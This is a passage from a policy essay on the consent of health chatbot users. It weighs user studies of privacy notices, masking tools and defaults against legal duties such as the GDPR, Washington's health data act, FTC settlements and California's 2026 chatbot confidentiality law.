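The company can also change the agreement after she has made it. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. US regulators have in some cases treated applying new terms to data a company already holds as unlawful. This gives users some protection, but they may not hear of the change in time to use it. The participants who chose Claude for its privacy promises would have had to notice when Anthropic began training on conversations by default, and then find the setting to turn this off.

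People whose information is shared by someone else may have no way to withdraw it. A father who pastes his daughter's psychiatric report into a chatbot can delete it later, but she can't, and she may not know it is there.

### How demanding the tests should be

If valid consent required a full understanding of every consequence, hardly anyone would validly consent to anything. People marry, take out mortgages and start new medicines without knowing how things will turn out. Solove thinks most privacy consent is fictitious, but he still doesn't want regulators to decide everything in advance. He accepts that some people gladly trade data for free services, and that autonomy requires some freedom to choose under imperfect conditions and even to choose badly.

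It can also be reasonable to accept a risk that nobody can measure. The woman with the raised ALT is worried, has nine days to wait, and could get an explanation now. The possible harm is vague, and even an expert couldn't put a number on it. Cofone's central point still holds despite the weaknesses of the experiment. A person who shares in those circumstances isn't necessarily irrational or indifferent to privacy.

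But her reasonable decision doesn't settle what the company may do with her report. She may be right to upload it and still not have agreed, in any sense that should count, to a use she couldn't have foreseen, just as a householder can sensibly give a cleaner a key without agreeing that the cleaner may copy it.

Medical consent is the closest comparison, and it doesn't meet the ideal either. American courts began to require informed consent only in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Even now, a patient who agrees to a liver biopsy can't judge the doctor's skill, and no one can tell her whether she will be one of the few who bleed. If that kind of consent is good enough for a biopsy, it may seem odd to demand more before someone discusses their liver with a chatbot.

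Yet a patient consenting to a biopsy has several advantages that a chatbot user lacks. Her doctor can usually give her a complication rate drawn from earlier patients. She can ask questions of someone who is obliged to act in her interest, and she can sue if the doctor is negligent. The hospital also won't change what she agreed to by updating its terms a year later. Doctors can rely on imperfectly informed consent partly because so much else protects a patient who misunderstands something, and a chatbot user who misunderstands the terms has far less protection.

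The tests also come out differently for different people, even when they accept the terms by clicking the same kind of button. Stephanie Landa, who stopped removing her name from her test results because of her cancer prognosis, had less reason than most to worry about what a company might infer in ten years' time. She had doctors, so the chatbot was not her only source of help, and she stood to gain enough that knowing the truth about the company's practices might not have changed her mind. A healthy 22-year-old with no doctor, who has drifted into telling a chatbot about his panic attacks, may never have decided to share that information at all, and it could be used against him for decades.

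## Choosing safeguards where consent is weak

Safeguards for health chatbots can be compared by how much the user must know before they protect her. Suppose a user is about to send a chatbot her lab report. A privacy notice helps only if she reads it, understands it and acts on it. A warning that appears when she presses send reaches her at the right moment, but she still has to decide whether it matters. If the company trains only on the chats of people who have opted in, she doesn't need to know anything until she is asked to opt in. A law against selling her results protects her even if she has never heard of it, just as a surgeon owes a duty of care even to a patient who misread the consent form.

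### Shorter notices

Ben-Shahar's simplified notices left people no better informed, and a notice can also change someone's mind in the company's favour. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated version of ChatGPT. One student found the setting that allows model training and said, "I would opt out of this," but left it on after reading the description, which matched ChatGPT's own. The researchers don't explain the change of mind. ChatGPT's label for the setting was "Improve the model for everyone", which mentions a benefit to other people but not that the company can't undo the training.

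Privacy notices sometimes improve because another company requires it. In November 2025, Apple began requiring app developers to get users' explicit permission before sharing their data with another company's AI. Healthcare Brew, a trade publication, reports that the mental health chatbot Ash then added a screen to its sign-up. Its privacy policy had mentioned outside partners without naming companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The new screen names them, states that they may receive users' messages but won't store or train on them, and asks users to tick a box.

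That notice is good because it is short and specific and appears before anyone types anything. But a person who wants to talk about his panic attacks will probably tick the box whatever is on the screen. His protection then comes from the partners' agreement to store nothing, which covers him whether or not he read about it. Some companies couldn't write such a notice accurately. An expert told Healthcare Brew that companies that build products on another firm's model can't always answer questions about what that firm does with the data.

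A line on the upload screen stating that HIPAA usually doesn't apply would still be worth adding, since it takes almost no effort. But users would not learn from it how likely any harm is.

### Warnings at the moment of sending

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues gave their students a panel that opens when a user presses send. It lists any names, email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth in the message. The user can replace each one with a label or a fake value, make an address or date of birth less specific, or send the message as it is. The panel also has shortcuts to the training and memory settings.

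The students did everyday tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease, first without the panel and then with it one to four days later. The researchers had planted personal details in the documents and didn't reveal that the study was about privacy. Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of considering privacy, and nobody looked for the privacy settings. With it, nine students tried to send flagged details. Three masked all of them, five masked some and one sent everything unchanged. Four students also began leaving out details by hand before sending.

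Disclosure itself therefore changed, at least during the session. But all ten students used the panel in their second session, so some of the change could come from practice. The details also belonged to invented people, although the researchers encouraged students to treat them as real. A frightened patient with her own lab report has more reason both to protect the details and to hurry.

The most useful result for health disclosure may be that only one student protected the health and financial information that the panel left unflagged. The researchers had left it unflagged deliberately, to see whether students would protect it unprompted. Four others noticed details such as an insurance ID, or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing, although the panel included a note that its list might be incomplete. A tool that flags names but not diagnoses may lead people to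 treat everything unflagged as safe.

One student turned off training and memory and then stopped masking details, explaining that the company had promised not to train on the chats. Brandimarte and colleagues similarly found that participants revealed more after they were given control over publication. But opting out of training doesn't stop an employee from reading a conversation or a thief from stealing it.

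The same students answered a survey at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) report in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* that the number who named masking as a way to protect themselves rose from three to all ten. The number who named the training opt-out fell from two to one, even though the panel had a button for it. Seven students described themselves as more aware of privacy or more careful. The follow-up measured only awareness, and nobody examined the students' later chats, so it is unknown whether they shared less.

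### Tools that find and remove personal details

A larger experiment gives better evidence on masking. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, which many people find awkward to admit. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's answers went straight to the researchers. The second could edit the transcript freely after the interview. The third could do the same, with software that highlighted personal details and offered to replace them with a label or a vaguer phrase.

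| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Change in personal details after editing | None | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Participants who removed any | None | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Personal details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |

Free editing failed because people mostly fixed typing errors or added to their answers, and some additions revealed more. The suggestions worked without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. Yet the two editing groups reported feeling similar control over their privacy, so a company couldn't judge such a tool by asking users how protected they feel.

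The published figures imply that the group with AI suggestions included about 0.18 personal details per message before any editing, roughly a quarter fewer than the other groups. This difference could be due to chance or to the researchers telling participants beforehand that software would check the transcript. Either way, part of the gap in the last row of the table existed before the masking.

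People who had revealed the most personal details also kept the most. The quarter of people who had revealed the fewest started with an average of 3.5 each and removed 62% of them. The quarter who had revealed the most started with an average of 13.3 each and removed 36%, leaving more than eight.

Participants edited their answers only after the interview, when the chatbot had already received them, so the experiment changed what the researchers kept but not what people told the chatbot. The software that searched for personal details was an OpenAI model, so looking for private information meant sending it to OpenAI. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues avoided this by running their detector inside the user's browser, but it only had to recognise details the researchers had planted. A detector for real lab reports would have to work on the user's device and handle documents nobody had prepared for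 it.

Masking can remove the woman's name and clinic from her report, but not the statin or the wine, because the answer depends on them. If she is logged in, the company can still connect the masked report to her account and email address. Masking would therefore protect her mainly from a reviewer who sees the text without the account or a model that memorises it, and much less from the company.

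### Defaults

Under an opt-in rule for model training, a company may not train on a conversation until the user agrees, so the chats of people who never change the setting stay out of training. In Malki and colleagues' UK sample, 7% had switched training off. At that rate, a company that trains by default could train on the chats of about 930 of every 1,000 users. If it needed users to opt in, and the same 7% did, it could train on the chats of about 70.

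The 70 is probably too low, because a company that needed permission would ask for it, and people often agree when asked. After the editing, Li and colleagues asked the 122 people in the two editing groups to share their original transcripts as well. Participants could refuse and still receive full payment. All of them agreed, including the 41 who had just used the tool to mask details. They may have trusted university researchers more than they would trust a company, but the result still casts doubt on how well an opt-in request protects people.

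*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, extended the privacy calculus to study people's willingness to join research that involves talking to a chatbot. Each of the 157 participants rated 12 study descriptions that varied in seven ways. Anonymisation and explicit consent made people more willing to join, while longer storage and wider access made them less willing. Using the data for model training or personalisation also made them more willing, even though it increases the risk of a leak. The researchers conclude that ethics boards should enforce safeguards even where participants don't object to a practice.

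Making the choice easy to find seems to matter. When the panel displayed ChatGPT's training setting, four of the ten students opted out, a much larger share than among the UK users, and five left it on. The students studied computer science, and the panel had just warned them about sensitive information, so four in ten is probably near the most that a shortcut to the setting can achieve.

The main weakness of a default is that whoever set it can change it, as Anthropic did in 2025. Exceptions can also undo a default, as when a thumbs-up overrides an opt-out. A default is more dependable if a law fixes it and limits how often, and in what words, the company may ask users to change it.

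### Duties that apply whatever the user agreed to

Purpose limits allow a company to use information only for specified ends. Under a strict limit, the woman's chatbot company could use her report only to answer her and keep the service secure. She would no longer have to imagine what the company might do with it in ten years, which even Solove finds impossible. But a limit excludes very little if the company can define its purpose as "improving our services". A purpose limit must also cover what the chatbot derives from the data, which OpenAI's current promise on connected records leaves out.

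Large providers already promise not to sell health data, so a ban on selling it would mainly help if a company changed its terms or was sold. It wouldn't stop a company from using the data for its own advertising, because the company can show someone an ad for liver supplements based on their test results without giving those results to anyone. A useful ban has to cover advertising as well as sales.

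Short retention limits the damage from harms that nobody foresaw. In the earlier example, a woman stood to lose 1,000 and the risk was 2% a year. If the company kept her results for four years, the expected harm was 80. If it deleted them automatically after 30 days, the expected harm would be about 1.6 (1,000 × 2% × 30/365), and she wouldn't have to remember to delete anything. But she would lose part of the benefit, because the chatbot couldn't compare a new result with her old ones. A court can also order a company to stop deleting data, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, and deletion doesn't undo any training already done on the data.

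Solove's article on murky consent proposes broader duties, including a duty of loyalty. This duty would bar a company from using a person's data to benefit itself at her expense, even if she had clicked to agree. It would cover uses a legislature hadn't thought of, such as a chatbot learning to keep lonely users talking because they reveal more. But the duty's flexibility also makes it vague. Courts would have to decide when a company's interest conflicts with a user's, and most free products involve some conflict.

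We can't learn much about these duties from experiments, because the duties don't work by changing what users do. The relevant evidence is whether companies comply, which outsiders can rarely see. If nobody checks whether companies follow a ban, it may protect the woman less than a masking tool she uses.

### How existing law combines consent with duties

The European Union's GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear statement, such as ticking a box beside a description of a specific use. Continuing to use the service isn't enough. A company that obtains consent must still collect data for specified purposes, take no more than it needs, delete it when the purpose has ended and set its defaults accordingly. It must also make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A user who ticks the box without reading therefore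 still has quite a lot of protection.

The explicit consent rule is awkward to apply to chatbots. People disclose health information in passing, such as in an email about a missed shift or a question about wine, so a company can't easily tell which messages need the extra consent. It could ask everyone for consent at sign-up, but people would then be agreeing before they knew what they would disclose.

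Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers consumer health data that HIPAA doesn't. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the collection is necessary for something the consumer asked for, and it needs a separate consent to share it. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. To sell the data, a company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. A Washington chatbot company could thus read a lab report without a consent screen if the user asked for an explanation of it. Training on the report looks like a separate purpose that would need consent, though a company might argue that improving the model is part of the service. The act also bans companies from drawing a virtual boundary around a clinic to track its visitors or send them health-related ads, even with consent.

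The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2023 it brought cases against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, which offers online counselling. The FTC alleged that both had shared users' health information with companies such as Facebook for advertising after promising to keep it private. Even an email address from BetterHelp was revealing, because it identified someone who had looked for therapy. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty, and BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds to customers.

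The two settlements combine the approaches. They require the companies to get users' express consent for some kinds of sharing, and they ban sharing health information with others for advertising even if users consent. But the orders bind only GoodRx and BetterHelp, and they came years after the sharing began. The cases also relied heavily on the companies' broken promises. A chatbot company whose terms openly allowed it to use health conversations for advertising would be harder to accuse of deception, even if no users had read them.

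### New US rules in 2026

California made the most relevant change this year. A law signed on 30 September will treat businesses that offer a "health care chatbot" as health care providers under the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). With some exceptions, the act already bars providers from selling medical information, using it for marketing or otherwise using it for purposes that care doesn't require. A violation that causes economic loss or personal injury is a crime. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

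Users have to do very little for this safeguard to work. Many people assume that a company handling medical information must keep it confidential as a doctor does, and for these chatbots the law will make that assumption roughly correct. The definition of chatbot information is also broad, covering what a consumer types, the records she connects and anything the chatbot generates or infers about her health.

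The definition of a health care chatbot is narrower, because the company must market the product "as facilitating or supporting health services to a consumer". OpenAI's health feature for ChatGPT seems to fit, since the company promotes it as a way to understand medical records. It is less clear whether the definition covers ordinary ChatGPT, or a chatbot that its owner never promotes for health, when somebody asks it about a lab result. Companies may also argue that their products aren't meant for diagnosis or treatment. The law could give a company a reason to stop mentioning health in its marketing while people kept asking the same questions.

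The confidentiality act has two other gaps. It protects only information that can identify the patient, so a company could still use chats after removing enough identifying details. Patients can also authorise further uses, which brings back the consent problem for anyone who signs without understanding.

California also widened the right to delete. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 923 lets consumers ask a business to delete personal information collected about them, not only what it collected from them directly. That appears to help the daughter whose father pasted her psychiatric report into a chatbot, though she would still have to find out that he had done it.

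Most other legislative activity has dealt with what chatbots do to their users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states this year. California's legislature passed one against offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). New York's new law bars 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot features for minors from January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A chatbot could comply with all of these laws and still train on a user's lab report. New York's law does require providers to check users' ages and then delete the age data, a small duty that doesn't depend on consent.

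The federal government has mostly relied on nonbinding recommendations, according to Healthcare Brew. In April the American Medical Association wrote to Congress asking for more disclosure, oversight and security for health chatbots. In June lawmakers proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. Such a ban would cover general-purpose chatbots, which California's law may not cover.

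### The case for keeping consent

Duties can protect uninformed people, but they can't replace consent, which lets a person decide whether to tell a chatbot anything and agree to optional uses that matter to her. Some of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees hoped their conversations would improve the technology for others. A total ban on training with mental health chats would take away the choice to allow this, both from them and from people who never wanted it.

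Rules can also deprive people of useful help. A law that barred chatbots from receiving health information would protect the woman's lab report but leave her without an explanation for nine days. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. This objection is weaker against rules that limit how companies use the information, because a company can explain a blood test without selling the results. Even so, a small developer might drop a health feature if it couldn't afford to comply.

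Another argument is that people want to be asked. One way to test it draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared, known as the transmission principle. When a patient tells her doctor about her drinking in confidence, the flow fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor passes the information on to an advertiser, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks those norms. The privacy calculus weighs one person's benefits against her risks, while contextual integrity is concerned with whether the flow is appropriate, and a person's agreement is only one of the terms that bear on that.

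*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory in a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, its location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether the user had been asked or told, and whether the company had anonymised the chats and removed identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate each use was, and how much it would concern them, from 0 to 100.

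In the reference scenario, a US hospital received anonymised chats to improve people's experience with AI, and the user had been asked for consent in advance. The estimated scores were 41 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows the change in points when one protection was missing.

| Change from the reference scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't know about the data collection | −4.2 | +2.4 |
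| The user knew, but nobody had asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| The chats were not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details stayed in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives their data. In their results, however, consent and anonymisation made sharing only slightly more acceptable. The largest effect was about an eighth of the standard deviation of individual appropriateness ratings, which was 31 points. Without any of the three protections, the average rating would fall from 41 to about 34. With all three, it stayed below 50, the middle of the scale, so the average participant still found sharing unacceptable.

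The experiment gives even less support to asking permission in itself. Participants rated scenarios where users were told about the collection roughly as highly as those where users were asked first, which suggests that they objected mainly to secrecy. The scenarios also didn't specify whether the user had agreed when asked. Participants who imagined refusing and having their chats shared anyway would have had little reason to rate that scenario highly.

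More surprisingly, ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was advertising or research on AI risks. If that were true in general, it would count against contextual integrity, in which the recipient matters a great deal. But Liu and colleagues' Chinese participants did distinguish between recipients. The American participants may have stopped reading closely, since they had 30 scenarios to rate and seven details changed each time. Combining details at random can also produce odd scenarios, such as a charity in China that wants someone's chats about work in order to fight terrorism. Many participants may have given similar ratings to anything that involved sharing their chats.

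The same survey contains better evidence for individual choice. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would give access to their chatbot history in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Answers averaged 61 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 34, so many people were keen and many others strongly opposed. Any single rule would go against what a large group wanted. Giving access to their email was much less popular, averaging 25. It is reasonable to rely on consent for an optional trade like this, provided that people can refuse without penalty and the company's other duties still apply to those who accept.

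### A safeguard for each failed test

For each of the four tests of consent, the table lists a safeguard that would still protect the woman with the raised ALT if her consent failed that test.

| Test her consent fails | Safeguard that doesn't depend on her consent | What it does for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | A duty of medical confidentiality on the chatbot company | Makes her belief that the chat is confidential largely true | California's version covers only chatbots marketed for health and lets patients authorise other uses |
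| Foreseeable consequences | A strict purpose limit, with no sale or advertising, that also covers inferences | Rules out most of the uses she couldn't have imagined | Outsiders can rarely check what a company does |
| A real alternative | A ban on making an answer conditional on data uses that the answer doesn't need | Lets her have the explanation without paying for it in other uses of her data | Doesn't give her a doctor, and the company still receives the report |
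| Ability to withdraw | Automatic deletion after a short period, and no model training on health conversations | Limits the harm even if she forgets to delete anything | Loses the history that makes later answers better, and a court can order the company to keep the data |
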